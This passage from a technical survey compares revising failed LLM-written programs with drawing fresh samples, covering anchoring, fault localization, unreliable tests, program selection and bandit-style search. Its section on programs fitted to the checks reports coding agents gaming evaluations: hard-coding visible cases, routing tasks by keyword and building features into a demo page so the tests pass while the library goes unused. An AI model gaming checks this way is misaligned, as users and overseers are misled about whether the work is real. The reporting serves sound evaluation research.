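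At 7B parameters, asking the model for a diagnosis gave the best result. It beat fresh samples by 0.8 points, or three tasks, but used 2.5 times as many tokens.

### Anchoring

Verma suspected that a model shown its failed program mostly edits it, and measured how much text each program shared with the one before. Between 33% and 68% of the programs written after seeing a failed one were nearly identical to it. Among fresh samples, 2% to 14% were nearly identical to the previous program. The models could have reproduced a program by chance in either case, so the difference between these figures is the effect of anchoring on the failed program.

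A long prompt might also distract a small model, regardless of its content. To test this, Verma put two solved examples from other tasks before the description. The success rate changed by at most about 2.5 points in either direction at any model size, and none of the changes were significant. This suggests that the model's own failed program does the harm, but the comparison is loose because the examples affected only one attempt per task, while the harm from showing the failed program built up over as many as eight.

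Asking the model to diagnose the bug weakened the anchoring. It cut the number of near-identical programs by about a third and was the best of the three revision prompts for the 3B and 7B models. Putting the bug into words may help a model abandon its first idea, though a fresh sample does this with far fewer tokens.

Anchoring can even keep a model from using feedback that contains the answer. *Seq@K* (2026), a study of how models respond to feedback over several attempts, gives an example in which the tests called a function by a name that the feedback showed, but no revision by Qwen3 Coder Flash defined it. On its fourth attempt, the model pointed out the mismatch, called it a copy-paste error in the problem and kept the old name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the same kind of feedback on the same task and fixed its code. The researchers selected this example, so it doesn't show how often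 this happens.

Verma then repeated the experiment with an unquantized version of the 1.5B model, which stores its weights at higher precision, and with two DeepSeek-Coder models. The placebo did worse than fresh samples in all six configurations, and the gap was smaller for models with better first attempts (correlation 0.96). Verma attributes this to stronger models being anchored to better failed programs.

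Part of this trend arises because a model that solves more tasks on its first attempt has fewer left to retry, so the choice of retry method affects a smaller share of the benchmark. The last column of the table therefore divides the loss by the share of tasks that the model failed at first.

| Model | Solved on first attempt | Loss from showing the failed program, in points of all tasks | Loss as a share of initially failed tasks |
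|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, unquantized | 56.1% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 56.6% | 6.1 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 | 7% |

By this measure, the loss shows no trend among the four smallest models and falls only for the two largest. Anchoring probably causes a smaller loss as models improve, but the evidence here comes from two models. Verma expects the loss to disappear not far beyond 7B.

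### Tasks that eight samples had failed

In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, Iscan used a similar design on tasks where a retry matters most. Three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters each wrote eight programs per task for HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Iscan kept 290 cases in which none of a model's eight programs passed the visible tests. Each method then got four more attempts per case, and a case counted as solved only if one of those programs passed both the visible and hidden tests.

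| What the prompt adds to the description | Average prompt length, in characters | Cases solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh sample) | 406 | 26 |
| A sentence saying that the solution failed | 478 | 23 |
| Up to six failed visible tests, without the program | 655 | 15 |
| Best failed program so far | 1,290 | 8 |
| Best failed program and general advice (placebo) | 1,476 | 11 |
| Best failed program and up to six failed visible tests | 1,483 | 26 |

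The placebo here is stricter than Verma's. It has the same program, layout and number of bullet points as the full feedback prompt, but the bullets list general requirements instead of test results.

Iscan compared methods by counting the cases that only one of them solved. Fresh samples solved 25 cases that the bare failed program did not, and missed 7 that it did, a net gain of 18. If the two methods were equally good, the chance that 25 or more of those 32 cases would favor fresh samples is about one in a thousand. Adding the failed tests to the program also gained 18 cases over the bare program (21 against 3). It gained 15 over the placebo (22 against 7), so the content of the tests seemed to matter.

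The test results only made up for the harm from showing the model its failed program. Full feedback and fresh sampling each solved 26 cases, but only six were the same. This small overlap is weak evidence for combining the methods, because at success rates this low, two separate runs of fresh sampling would also solve largely different cases.

Adding the sentence about failure alone lost only three cases, so it wasn't the main problem. The harm may come from the failed program itself or from the longer prompt it requires, and this experiment can't separate the two. It is also unclear why giving the failed tests without the program did worse than fresh samples, 15 against 26, even though the added information was all correct.

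The benefit of test content held up poorly in further checks. On 60 other cases, full feedback solved two fewer than the placebo. Iscan then reexamined the original data and found that feedback had done well on near misses, where the best failed program already passed at least a third of the visible tests. Feedback solved 10 more of these cases than fresh samples did, but 8 fewer of the cases where the best program had passed no visible tests.

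That pattern would make sense, because a program that is almost right is worth editing. Iscan tested it with new samples on 69 near misses. Feedback beat fresh samples by six cases, which could be chance, and beat the placebo by one. A record of what the program had returned on each test, including the size of the error, also beat the placebo by only one. The effect shrank in this new test, as effects found by searching through old data often do.

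### Do the two studies disagree about test results?

Verma found no detectable benefit from the content of a test result, while Iscan's main experiment found a clear one. Both tested Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B on the same benchmark, where the content made no difference in Verma's experiment but gained four cases out of 47 in Iscan's.

Verma's and Iscan's results differ less than their conclusions do. Across Verma's six configurations, test results improved scores by 0 to 2.6 points over the placebo. The 2.6-point gain, at 3B, represents 10 of the 152 tasks that the model had failed, or about 7%. Iscan's gain of 15 cases out of 290 is about 5%. Verma's experiment was too small to distinguish an effect of this size from zero, so both sets of results are compatible with a small benefit.

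The designs also differ in ways that could make test results more useful in Iscan's experiment:

- Iscan's prompts included up to six failed tests, and Verma's appear to have reported a single failing input with its expected and actual output.
- Iscan showed the best failed program so far, so a bad revision didn't replace a better one. Verma's loop passed along the model's previous attempt.
- Iscan's cases had already defeated eight samples, while many of Verma's tasks had failed only once and were easy enough for any retry to solve.
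- Iscan's instruction asked for a "different" solution, which may have weakened the anchoring.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Scoring can't explain the difference, because Verma used the same tests for feedback and scoring, which would have made feedback look better.

Both studies found that showing a small model its failed program without test results is worse than asking again, and neither found that full feedback beats fresh samples. But they are not independent confirmations, since both used Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder models on short Python functions, and each had a single author.

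### Editing only the suspicious lines

A test result can also tell a system where to look. Fault localization uses tests to estimate which lines contain the bug, on the principle that a line is suspicious if failing tests run it and passing tests don't. A common formula, called Ochiai, gives each line the score

suspiciousness = f / √(F × (f + p))

where F is the number of failing tests, f is the number of failing tests that run the line, and p is the number of passing tests that run it. With one failing test and two passing ones, a line that only the failing test runs scores 1. A line that all three tests run scores 1/√3, or about 0.58.

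Jha tested whether this information helps more than a fresh attempt. The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-26B on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and recent LiveCodeBench problems. For each failed program, a model either wrote a new solution from the description or rewrote only the most suspicious lines, given the code before and after them. As a control, the model rewrote the same number of lines at a random place in the program. Each method got 16 attempts. No prompt included the test output, so the experiment isolates the value of knowing where the bug probably is.

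Edits to random lines were correct in 1.1% of attempts, compared with 4.4% for edits to the suspicious lines and 10.1% for fresh solutions. Choosing the suspicious lines therefore probably helped, but the advantage over random lines was clear only when Jha pooled the three models. Fresh solutions beat the suspicious-line edits by 7.1 points for Qwen2.5-Coder and 9.1 for Qwen3.6. Gemma did slightly better with edits, though on too few tasks to be sure. The gap was largest for a fourth model that Jha added later, Mistral-Small-24B, with 11.9% for fresh solutions and 0.6% for edits.

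As the first section showed, the shorter edits are a better use of tokens only when the budget is too small for one whole program. Above that, fresh solutions do better and the gap widens. By the sixteenth attempt, they had solved 27.8% of the tasks, against 6.8% for edits. The break-even point of 372 tokens is an average over very different tasks. A whole solution took from about 119 to 1,213 tokens, depending on the model and benchmark.

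The edits failed partly because the surrounding code anchored the model to the original lines. In 48.9% of attempts, the model wrote back exactly what Jha had removed. When Jha widened the typical edit from one line to five, the exact copying nearly stopped, but fresh solutions still did better. Changing a few lines won't help if the surrounding code takes the wrong approach.

### How often tests can point to the bug

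These results overstate what a real system could do with fault localization. To get enough failed programs to compare, Jha located the bugs with extra tests that a user wouldn't have. The method worked on 177 of 488 failed programs with those tests, but on 44 (9%) with only the visible tests.

On those 44 programs, edits succeeded in 10.7% of attempts and fresh solutions in 12.4%, a much smaller gap than in the main results. Tests that a user can see may also tend to catch simpler bugs, which are easier to fix with a small edit. With so few programs, Jha couldn't establish which method was better.

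The most common obstacle was the one from the first section: 212 of the 488 programs passed every visible test, like program C in the worked example. That leaves nothing to locate and no failure to report. (What a system can do about it is the subject of "Tests that miss bugs, and choosing among candidates".)

Stronger tests remove most of that obstacle, but another remains. In a short function, nearly every line runs on every input, so they all get the same score. Program A, if written as a single line that adds up the even positions, would be an extreme case. Even with the extra tests, most of the programs that Jha couldn't use had more than 60% of their lines tied for most suspicious. The method would distinguish lines better in longer programs with many branches, but Jha tested only functions and small classes.

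### Advice that doesn't depend on the failure

In a robot-control experiment in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh found that retries with added guidance had a recovery rate of 85.3%, compared with 68.3% for fresh samples. The retry prompts left out the failed program, which avoided anchoring the model to it. When the prompts included the program and asked for an edit, with the same guidance, the recovery rate fell to 21.4%. The editing prompt also had different instructions, which may explain part of the drop.

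Since the guidance didn't have to match the failure, Aphale and Singh tried including it from the start. On 700 new scenes, this raised the success rate of the first program from 19.3% to 36.9%. Within six attempts, 92.4% of the scenes succeeded, compared with 89.6% when the system added guidance only after a failure and 73.1% with fresh samples. The prompt with guidance from the start also used slightly different instructions, so the guidance may not account for all of the improvement. Still, if the same message helps after most failures, it is worth trying in the original prompt.

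General advice can also be wrong for a particular task. One task required the robot to grip a nut by its rim, but the guidance said to grip objects at the center. Guided retries recovered 82.5% of the failures on that task, while fresh samples recovered 97.5%.

Feedback may help a model more when it is better than what the model could write itself. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, tested thirteen open models with up to 120 billion parameters, giving each up to ten attempts per problem. On Codeforces problems, the models solved 52.8% on average when they could see their earlier attempts but got no comments. This rose to 57.0% when each model wrote comments on its own attempts and to 68.7% with comments from the best of the other models.

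The 68.7% is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best commenter for each model after seeing the results. The comparison also doesn't include fresh samples. But it suggests that feedback helps most when it adds information the model lacks, as Olausson and colleagues also found with GPT-4 and human explanations.

### Stronger models

All the placebo experiments on code so far used models that are small by current standards and didn't reason at length before answering. (Jha turned off Qwen3.6's reasoning.) The closest experiment on stronger models is in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). It used gpt-5.4-mini and the larger gpt-5.4, both from March 2026, as agents that fix real bugs in Python projects. An agent reads files, edits code and runs tests over several steps, so its failed attempt is a whole transcript and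 not just a program.

The researchers made six first attempts at each of 75 bugs. They then retried every failure, starting again from the original code and varying the information provided about the failed attempt. The table gives the share of failures that each kind of retry fixed, judged by the tests that had revealed the bug.

| What the retry prompt adds | gpt-5.4-mini, 156 failures | gpt-5.4, 85 failures |
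|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 48% |
| A notice that the previous attempt failed | 31% | 41% |
| The notice and a lesson that the model wrote about the failure | 37% | 47% |
| The notice and the transcript of the failed attempt | 43% | 58% |

Seeing the failed attempt seems to help here. The transcript beat the notice by 12.2 points for gpt-5.4-mini, the only significant difference in the experiment. The gain for gpt-5.4 was larger, at 16.5 points, but less certain because there were fewer failures. Verma and Iscan found the opposite when they showed small models their failed programs without test results. But the transcript includes the test output, so the gain may come from that output, from the record of what the agent tried, or from both. The written lesson, which requires an extra model call, did no better than the transcript it was based on.

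Part of the gain seems to come from getting the agent to edit code at all. In an earlier run with gpt-5.4-mini, 30.9% of plain retries ended without changing any Python file, compared with 13.8% of retries with the transcript. Among retries that edited a file changed by the real fix, 44.3% of the plain ones succeeded, compared with 46.4% of those with the transcript. Almost all retries that edited a file edited the right one, so the transcript didn't help much in finding it. The agents had only eight steps, and a larger budget might have left fewer plain retries unfinished.

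The baseline also has more information than a fresh sample in the other experiments, because every prompt, including the plain one, contained the output of the failing tests on the original code. The experiment therefore measures how much remembering an attempt helps, not how much having any test output helps. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) studies agents that are not allowed to run code (see "Coding agents on whole repositories").

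The outcome depended much more on the bug than on the prompt. The earlier run compared five kinds of retry on 181 failures. Every retry failed on 63 of them and succeeded on 17. Ye and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a 7-point gain would take 106 to 210 bugs with at least one failure, but their first run had 52.

The transcript's apparent benefit also shrank when each project's full test suite was run. Of the 71 successful retries with the transcript, 11 failed other tests that the real fix passes, compared with 3 of the 54 successful plain retries. When only patches that broke nothing else are counted, the transcript's lead over a plain retry falls from 9.4 points to 5.0. The numbers are small, and some of these failures were trivial, such as a test that checks code formatting. But an agent that has seen how its last patch failed may write the next one to pass the tests it failed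 and miss the rest of the problem.

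## Tests that miss bugs, and choosing among candidates

Both strategies usually submit a program because it passed the visible tests, so both depend on how many wrong programs those tests let through. Suppose that a fraction p of the model's programs for a task is correct and that a fraction f of the wrong ones passes the visible tests anyway. If every correct program passes, a passing program picked at random is correct with probability

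p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.05 and f = 0.10, this is 0.05/0.145, or about 34%, regardless of the number of samples. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one program passes, but about two in three passing programs are wrong. The table is for a system that picks a passing program at random and submits nothing if none passes.

| Samples | At least one is correct | The submitted program is correct |
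|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 34% |

Halving f to 0.05 would raise the limit to 51%, about as much as doubling p would (53%). On a harder task with p = 0.01 and f still at 0.1, the limit drops to 9%, so passing the tests is the weakest evidence of correctness on the tasks that need the most attempts.

Real values of f vary a lot. In Jha's audit of short functions, f was about 0.43, which would put the limit at 11% for p = 0.05. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) found that 16.38% of faulty repairs by language models passed every test the developers had written, which would put the limit at 24% for the same p. Ordinary tests also systematically miss some bugs. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) looks at code that has to change because a library it uses has changed, and typical inputs often don't trigger the new behavior.

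The same limit applies to a revision loop that stops at its first passing program, with p and f now describing revisions. Revision can raise p, but it can also raise f, because the prompt contains a test's input and expected output. If revision doubles p to 0.10 and raises f to 0.25, the loop reaches a passing program more than twice as fast, but that program is correct only 31% of the time.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) reports that when models refined their patches against model-written tests, 14 of 22 patches failed the hidden tests. When the model saw only a pass/fail flag, its patches passed the generated tests less often, but they also passed the hidden tests slightly less often. These are small numbers, and some of the generated tests may have been wrong.

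The 34% applies to a random choice. A batch of fresh samples often contains several passing programs that a system can compare, while a loop that stops at its first pass produces only one.

### Filtering, grouping and CodeT

After discarding the programs that fail the visible tests, a system can group the survivors by what they do:

1. Run every surviving program on extra inputs. Nobody needs to know the right outputs.
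2. Put programs that return the same outputs on every input into one group.
3. Submit a program from the largest group.

Programs C and E from the first section both passed the three visible tests. On the extra input [−3, 2], C returns 0 and E returns −3. If six of ten survivors behave like E and four like C, the system chooses from the larger group and submits a correct program. The method relies on correct programs agreeing, wrong ones failing in different ways, and at least one input separating them. If no extra list contains a negative odd number, C and E end up in the same group.

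AlphaCode grouped its programs this way in 2022. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had the model write tests with expected outputs as well as programs. CodeT runs every program on every generated test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group's score is the number of programs in it times the number of tests they pass. In an example where the task is to square a number, two programs pass the same three tests, for a score of 6, and a third program, in a group by itself, passes four tests, for a score of 4. CodeT submits one of the first two programs because their group has the higher score.

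With 100 programs per task from the strongest Codex model, a random pick solved 47.0% of HumanEval, grouping by output 55.1% and CodeT 65.8%. At least one of the 100 programs was correct on 92.1% of tasks, so selection still missed many tasks that the model had solved. CodeT assumes that two wrong programs rarely agree by chance. But the same model writes the programs and the tests, so if it wrongly counts "even positions" from one, it may make that mistake in both, and the wrong programs will then pass the wrong tests.

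Li and colleagues, whose temperature experiments with Code Llama came up earlier, compared these methods on the same 50 programs per task.

| How the system chooses | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.2% | 41.9% | 13.3% |
| CodeT | 43.3% | 49.4% | 19.6% |
| Closest agreement with the other programs on generated inputs | 46.0% | 48.7% | 20.8% |
| Visible tests only | 59.7% | 60.8% | 29.6% |
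| Visible tests, then closest agreement | 64.2% | 61.6% | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice | 76.2% | 72.0% | 44.1% |

Filtering with the few visible tests helped more than either method of measuring agreement, and adding agreement helped a little more. But when the system required identical outputs on every generated input, the HumanEval+ score after filtering fell to 46.8%, well below the score from filtering alone. This is probably because some generated inputs are invalid and correct programs handle them differently, so the strict rule puts those programs in separate groups. The same rule scored 71.8% when it used the inputs, but not the outputs, of the hidden tests. A real system wouldn't have those inputs, but the result suggests that good inputs are what the method lacks.

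### Better inputs

Two methods from 2026 look for test inputs without asking a model for them. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuzzer, a tool that mutates inputs and keeps those that make a program run new parts of its code. The fuzzer runs on one candidate for a minute. The system then runs all 18 candidates on those inputs, splits the candidates into two groups by how often their outputs differ, and submits the most central program of the larger group.

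This raised GPT-5 nano from 82.5% to 87.1% on LiveCodeBench without using visible tests. It did better than voting with model-written tests on six of seven models, and on one of them it used 1.1 million input tokens, compared with 6.9 million for voting. Since the fuzzer explores only one candidate's code, it could miss inputs that matter only to a branch the candidate lacks.

*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the other method, which treats the input as an unknown and uses a constraint solver to search for a value on which two programs differ. If the solver finds no difference within a time limit, the system treats the two programs as equivalent. On one problem, all ten candidates passed the visible tests, but the solver found that two of them gave different outputs for [0, 0, −1]. It eventually split the ten into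 four groups, the largest of which held seven programs, all correct.

The table gives average scores over seven models with 4 to 20 billion parameters and ten programs per task.

| How the system chooses | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 75.4% | 56.5% |
| The model picks the best of its own programs | 76.1% | 56.9% |
| CodeT | 79.3% | 61.1% |
| Visible tests, then the solver's largest group | 82.6% | 64.7% |
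| Perfect choice | 87.3% | 70.4% |

The solver method closed about 60% of the gap between a random and a perfect choice, and CodeT closed about a third. But the comparison isn't quite even, because Cho and colleagues describe filtering by visible tests for their own method but not for CodeT. Without the filter, their scores dropped by 4.4 and 4.0 points, to slightly below CodeT's. Most of the lead over CodeT therefore seems to come from the visible tests, which fits the Code Llama results.

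The ceiling from the formula also shows up in these data. For gpt-oss-20b on LiveCodeBench, going from 5 to 20 programs per problem raised coverage from 93.6% to 98.2%, but the score after selection rose from 87.9% to 88.8%, a gain of about four problems.

### When correct programs are rare

Choosing the largest group works only if correct programs outnumber those with any one kind of mistake, and on very hard problems they don't. Samadi and colleagues tested the method on the 5,000 programs per subtask from their 2025 Olympiad experiment. Submissions that started with the largest groups scored 299.9 points, and random choices scored 300.1.

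The system scored 447 points by ranking groups of programs in a tournament. The model compares the program with the longest reasoning in each group with programs from ten other groups, and the groups with the most wins rank first. In 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best program was in one of the top 50 groups. Running more test inputs made the groups purer but also smaller and more numerous, so the tournament had more groups to rank.

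This looks inconsistent with the table above, where a model judging its own programs did hardly better than chance, and gpt-oss-20b did worse than chance on HumanEval+ (78.0% against 82.0%). But the setups are very different: Cho and colleagues asked small models to pick one of ten programs, while Samadi and colleagues had a larger reasoning model make many pairwise comparisons.

A learned ranker is a model trained to judge whether a program is correct. Its training data are programs labeled correct or incorrect by running them on reliable tests. The system submits the candidate that the ranker rates highest. A 2022 ranker had the best HumanEval result before CodeT, 42.7%. Rankers need no tests at selection time, but they also make mistakes. *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (2026) trains the code-writing model to judge programs as well, and reports that generating one program with the trained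 model comes close to the accuracy of sampling several with the original model and using it to judge them.

### Tests that the model writes for itself

Tasks often come with no visible tests, so the model has to write its own. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked four models to write ten tests per task and then revise their programs up to twice. The table shows the share of HumanEval+ tasks solved.

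| Model | First program | Revised with the benchmark's tests | Revised with its own tests | Own tests, told only pass or fail | Shown variable values, no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% | 86.6% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% | 86.6% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% | 69.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% | 79.3% | 82.3% |

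All four models did worse when they revised their code using their own tests than when they didn't revise it, and more detailed feedback lowered performance further. The cause was errors in the tests. About 90% of the expected outputs GPT-4o wrote for HumanEval were right, but only 59% of the tasks had a full set of correct outputs.

If GPT-4o's first program is correct on 88 of 100 tasks, and 41% of its test sets contain an error regardless of the task, about 36 correct programs fail a faulty test and at most 12 programs fail because they are wrong. This overstates the false alarms somewhat, since models probably write better tests for tasks they can solve. Still, the researchers found more false alarms than real failures on HumanEval and MBPP.

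On LiveCodeBench, where more of the first programs were wrong, a failed test was better evidence of a bug. GPT-4o rose from 46.0% to 49.1% when told only whether its program passed or failed, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 55.8% to 49.3% when given full details. Showing the model its program's variable values, without an expected output, avoids the wrong verdicts. With this method, three of the models solved one more task each on HumanEval+ and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved three fewer, so the differences could be noise. The study has no comparison with fresh samples.

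Faulty tests do less harm in selection than in debugging. If only a fraction s of correct programs passes, the formula becomes

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

and the result depends on f/s. Selection works as long as correct programs pass noticeably more often than wrong ones, which is why CodeT could gain from imperfect tests. A revision loop acts on every failure, including the false ones.

Researchers have tried to improve both numbers. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) trains a model to write tests that correct programs pass and wrong ones fail, then submits the candidate program that passes the most tests in a shared pool. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the agreement from CodeT to throw out bad tests rather than to choose programs. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), a Claude agent wrote tests for 41 recent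 Codeforces problems. The programs it checked had all passed the official examples, and its tests caught more of the wrong ones than tests from any of five other sources, at every limit on the number of inputs.

*TDD-Agent* (2026) lets the model revise both the code and the tests when something fails. This makes sense when either could be wrong, but the model could also pass by weakening the tests.

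### MineValiCoder and TEX

Two systems from the second half of 2026 try to get reliable revision out of unreliable tests. The first is by Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MineValiCoder*, and works in four steps:

1. Qwen3-4B, a small model, writes eight separate sets of tests from the task description.
2. For each test, the system hides the expected output and asks the model to work it out again. It keeps the test only if the two answers match.
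3. Eight revision loops run in parallel, one per set of tests. A loop works on one failing test at a time and accepts a revision only if it fixes that test and breaks none that passed before. After several tries it gives up on the test, which may be wrong.
4. The system runs the eight resulting programs on all the tests. Programs score higher for passing high-scoring tests, and tests score higher when high-scoring programs pass them. The system repeats the calculation until the scores settle. It drops any program that fails a test scoring higher than one it passes, then submits the best of the rest.

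The check in step 2 raised the share of correct tests from 80.7% to 93.3% on HumanEval and from 72.9% to 84.1% on APPS, but it can't catch a mistake the model makes twice. With GPT-4 writing the programs, the full system solved 96.3% of HumanEval problems, compared with 92.1% for CodeT and 80.1% for a single program. On 150 APPS problems, it solved 64.0%, compared with 45.3% for CodeT and 30.7% for a single program.

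Zhao and colleagues also tested the system on HumanEval with one part removed at a time. It solved nine fewer tasks (5.5 points) without the check on the tests, six fewer without the joint scoring, and four fewer without revision. Revision therefore contributed the least, though the differences are small. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare the system, which used about 32,000 tokens per APPS problem, with fresh samples using the same number of tokens.

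*TEX* (Gokul, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that when an agent's patch fails the agent's own test, either could be wrong. Four agents each write a test and a patch for the same bug, and every test is run on every patch. A test that fails on all four patches is probably too strict, and a patch that fails most of the tests probably doesn't fix the bug. Each agent sees the results for its own test and patch and tries again, for three rounds.

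The main evaluation used SWT-Bench Verified, which asks for a test that reproduces a real bug. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 77.4% of the bugs before any feedback, 84.1% after one round and 84.4% after three. TEX then chose among the four tests for each bug. It dropped those that passed on the original buggy code and took the one that passed on the most patches. This raised the success rate to 86.4%. Choosing a successful test whenever there was one among the four would have given 89.2%.

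In a comparison on 42 bugs, agents that saw only their own results reached 63.1% after three rounds, while agents that shared results reached 66.7%. The difference is one or two bugs, which is weak evidence that sharing is responsible for the improvement. If all four agents overlook the same kind of bug, running their tests on each other's patches won't reveal it.

The gains on fixing bugs were much smaller. Over three rounds, feedback raised the share of correct patches from 57.8% to 59.8%, but the share of bugs with at least one correct patch among the four fell from 68.4% to 67.9%. Always choosing a correct patch from the original four, when there was one, would have gained more than ten points, but Gokul and colleagues don't report how well the tests pick out correct patches. The full procedure costs 12 times as much as one agent. Stopping after one round cuts that cost by two-thirds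 and loses 0.3 points on the test-writing benchmark.

### Programs fitted to the checks

Software engineers studied this problem in automatic bug fixing long before language models. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) traces the terms used to describe it. A *plausible* patch passes all the tests yet is wrong, and an *overfitting* patch passes because the tests are weak. In one example from *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, a copying function failed when called with the arguments 0 and −1. The model's patch avoided that failure but didn't make the function copy correctly.

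Coding agents that work for hours against a set of checks have more room to fit their programs to those checks. *SpecBench* (2026) tests for this on 30 large tasks, from JSON parsers to operating system kernels. Its visible tests check features one at a time, and its hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The gap between an agent's visible and hidden test scores measures how far it has fitted its program to the visible tests.

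In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build or improve other agents. Eleven runs that built an agent from scratch finished with at least 90 points on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. Fitting to the visible cases explains only part of this gap, because most of the hidden runs examined for this kind of task crashed, timed out or failed another basic check. But in 14 of 25 optimization runs, the agents had written code for specific visible cases. Two DeepSeek models sorted tasks by keyword and sent them to instructions written for the visible categories. Their scores rose by 8.1 and 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by about 15 on the hidden ones.

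Good tests don't rule this out either. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a working data table written in React, a web framework, and asked them to rebuild it as a reusable library in Angular, another framework. The researchers scored the results with 222 tests that operated a demo page. A faithful library would pass them all. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run the tests while it worked and see their names and whether each passed, but not their code.

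The six runs without the tests all produced real but incomplete libraries, which passed 148 to 189 tests. Of the other twelve runs, eleven passed 221 or 222, and the twelfth, in which the agent never ran the tests, passed 161. But in seven of the eleven, the agent had built at least one of the four main features, such as sorting or column resizing, directly into the demo page, and the library's version was unused or missing. When the researchers disabled resizing in one GPT-5.5 library, all 29 resizing tests still passed. Disabling it in a Claude Opus 4.7 library that the demo did use broke 12 of the 29.

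GPT-5.5 did this in five of its six runs with the tests available, and Opus 4.7 in two of six. Half of the prompts called the tests a development aid and not the goal. Opus 4.7 didn't do it with those prompts, but GPT-5.5 still bypassed its library in both of the runs where it used the tests. With one task and three runs per setting, the experiment can't show how common the behavior is, but it does show that f depends on what the user asked for. These tests had an f close to zero as a check on how the table behaves, but they couldn't detect a missing library.

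## Search methods that choose between a fresh sample and a revision

A plan such as "ten programs, then one revision of each" treats every task alike. The break-even rule suggests choosing between a fresh sample and a revision after each failure, by comparing their chances of success. These chances are unknown for a new task, so search methods estimate them along the way, mostly from the share of tests that each program passes.

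### The tree of possible programs

Olausson and colleagues stopped their repair trees after one revision, but the tree of all possible programs is infinite. A fresh sample widens the tree by adding a program directly under the root, while a revision deepens it by adding a program under the one it revises. A search policy is a rule for choosing where to branch next.

Tang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, compared three simple policies with one of their own:

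- Greedy search always revises the program that passes the most tests. The user gives the task description a score too, such as 0 or 0.5, and the system draws a fresh sample when no program scores higher.
- Breadth-first search gives every program the same number of revisions before it goes a level deeper.
- Fixed-width search writes a set number of initial programs and then extends each chain of revisions in turn, never revising the same program twice. A larger budget makes the chains longer.

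The ordinary revision loop is fixed-width search with a width of one, and repeated sampling is a tree that stays one level deep.

Greedy search can spend a whole budget on one near miss that no revision will fix. The other two policies spend as much on hopeless programs as on promising ones. Exploitation means working further on the most promising program, and exploration means trying new or neglected ones. A good policy needs some of both, in proportions that depend on the task. (Evolutionary search, which keeps a population of programs and mutates or combines them, faces the same tradeoff; see "Optimisation tasks, where every attempt gets a score".)

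### REx: each program as a slot machine

Tang and colleagues' own policy, REx, treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds and has to learn the odds while playing. In REx, each program is an arm, and pulling the arm means revising that program. The reward is 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise. Each failed revision is also a new program, so it adds an arm.

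For each program, REx keeps a beta distribution over θ, the chance that one revision will fix it:

θ ~ Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h) + N)

Here h is the share of tests the program passes, N is the number of failed revisions of it so far, and C is a constant that the user sets. Before any revision, the distribution is the one a person would hold after seeing C earlier revisions of the program, a share h of them successful. Each call to the model then works as follows:

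1. REx draws a random θ for every program from that program's distribution.
2. It revises the program with the highest draw. The prompt includes one of the tests that the program failed, picked at random.
3. If the new program passes every test, the search stops. Otherwise REx adds one to N for the program it revised and puts the new program in the pool with N = 0.

This method, called Thompson sampling, picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one. An empty program stands for the task description alone, so "revising" it produces a fresh sample. The empty program's h is unknown, so REx leaves out the C terms and gives it Beta(1, 1 + N), whose mean falls from 1/2 at the start to 1/(2 + N) after N fresh samples.

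The mean of a beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of the two, which here gives

mean of θ = (1 + C·h) / (2 + C + N)

The paper gives the denominator of the mean as 2 + 2C + N, which doesn't follow from its own distribution. With C = 20, a program that passes 80% of its tests would have a starting mean of 17/42, or 0.40, although the paper describes the starting beliefs as centered around h, which is 0.8 here. The error doesn't affect the algorithm, which draws from the distribution and never uses the mean.

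With the correct formula and C = 20, a program that passes 80% of the tests starts at 17/22, or 0.77, and one that passes 50% starts at 11/22, or one half. After 12 failed revisions, the first program also falls to one half (17/34). Reaching one half takes 3 failed revisions with C = 5 and 60 with C = 100, so a larger C makes the search greedier.

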